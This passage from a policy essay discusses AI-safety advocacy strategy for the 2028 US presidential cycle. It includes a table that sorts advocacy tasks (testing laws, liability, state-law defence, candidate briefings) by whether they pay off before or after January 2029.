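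None of the leading contenders is an obvious champion for the cause. Prediction markets gave an outsider less than a 20% chance, so a new candidate is unlikely to solve the problem. Herd agreed and said he would rather show contenders who can win how the arguments could help their campaigns. Two years is a reasonable time for a politician with few fixed views on AI to learn about it. But it would be hard to tell whether a candidate who adopted the cause this way was sincere, and sincerity was the point of concentrating on the primaries.

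The next presidential term has 25% of the importance weight on Greenblatt's figures, 24% after the adjustment for leverage, and 15% even with the short-timeline weights. So although 2029 may be too late, work on the 2028 candidates is a fairly good investment across very different timelines. But it can't be the whole plan for someone who puts 80% of the weight on the present term.

One critic still considered it strictly worse than acting now, for instance by campaigning to make companies liable for harm their algorithms cause. Herd worried that liability would prevent small accidents that might otherwise alarm the public in time. The critic compared this to driving without a seatbelt so that minor crashes will teach you to be careful. Herd replied that the value of liability depends on whether present safety methods will work for more capable systems. If they will, liability encourages companies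 to use them, but if they won't, it may hide the problem until the systems are too powerful to correct. But accidents can hurt people and lead to bad laws, so depending on them is a poor plan even if Herd is right about their effect on public opinion.

Herd also accepts that a president who controls AI companies could abuse that power. The June letter shows that the tools already exist, so the risk doesn't depend on what advocates do. But the risk gives advocates a reason to ask candidates for limits on executive power as well as action on AI.

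### Sorting the work

Advocates can plan their time by sorting tasks into three groups: those useful only before January 2029, those useful only if important decisions remain afterward, and those useful in both cases.

| Task | When it pays | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Get the White House to publish and strengthen its testing framework | Only before 2029 | It rests on an order that the next president can revoke |
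| Hold companies to the September accord | Only before 2029 | They made the promise to this administration, and no statute backs it |
| Build ties with Trump's political appointees | Only before 2029 | Nearly all of them will leave when he does |
| Write AI plans for candidates who hold no office, and find staff for them | Only after 2029 | They have no power before the inauguration |
| Recruit candidates for Congress | Only after 2029 | Apart from special elections, they can't take a seat earlier |
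| Pass a liability law | Mostly after 2029 | Lawsuits take years, though some companies may become more careful at once |
| Pass a law requiring independent tests | Both | It could start in 2028, and a new president can't revoke it |
| Draft bills that either party could introduce | Both | Officials can use them after an accident under any government |
| Obtain sworn testimony and incident records | Both | They inform the 2027 debate, and nobody can make published facts secret again |
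| Defend state laws in court | Both | The laws apply now, and a ruling will bind later administrations |
| Help agencies hire and train permanent staff who can test models | Both | Many will stay when the president changes |
| Brief contenders who already hold office | Both | Vance, Rubio, Ossoff and Ocasio-Cortez can act now and may have more power in 2029 |

Whether a task depends on the next president could change. The testing framework would have lasting value if the government published its findings, or if the NSA's permanent staff kept using the tests under another name. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes ways to strengthen the June order, and Congress could write the same ideas into law. State laws already need defenders, since the Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic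 discrimination, according to Pillsbury (2026).

Tasks that are useful no matter when transformative AI arrives or who wins in 2028 deserve most of the effort. Few of them require advocates to join a party. A testing law needs support from Republican senators, and an agency's permanent staff are supposed to be nonpartisan.

Work that depends on the next president also needs to start early. Leicht points out that candidates won't take a new organization seriously until it has a track record, experienced staff and tested messages, and it can't acquire these a few months before a primary. He wants several separate groups because different candidates listen to different people. A conservative may refuse to meet a donor with roots in the Democratic establishment, and a left-wing populist may avoid anyone connected to an AI company.

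Doing this work too publicly could hurt the chance of passing a law in 2027. If advocates persuade contenders to campaign on AI that spring, those contenders and their allies in Congress will have less reason to settle the issue in the summer. Advocates can avoid much of this problem by briefing candidates privately while Congress is considering a bill, and asking for public commitments only after it has passed or failed.
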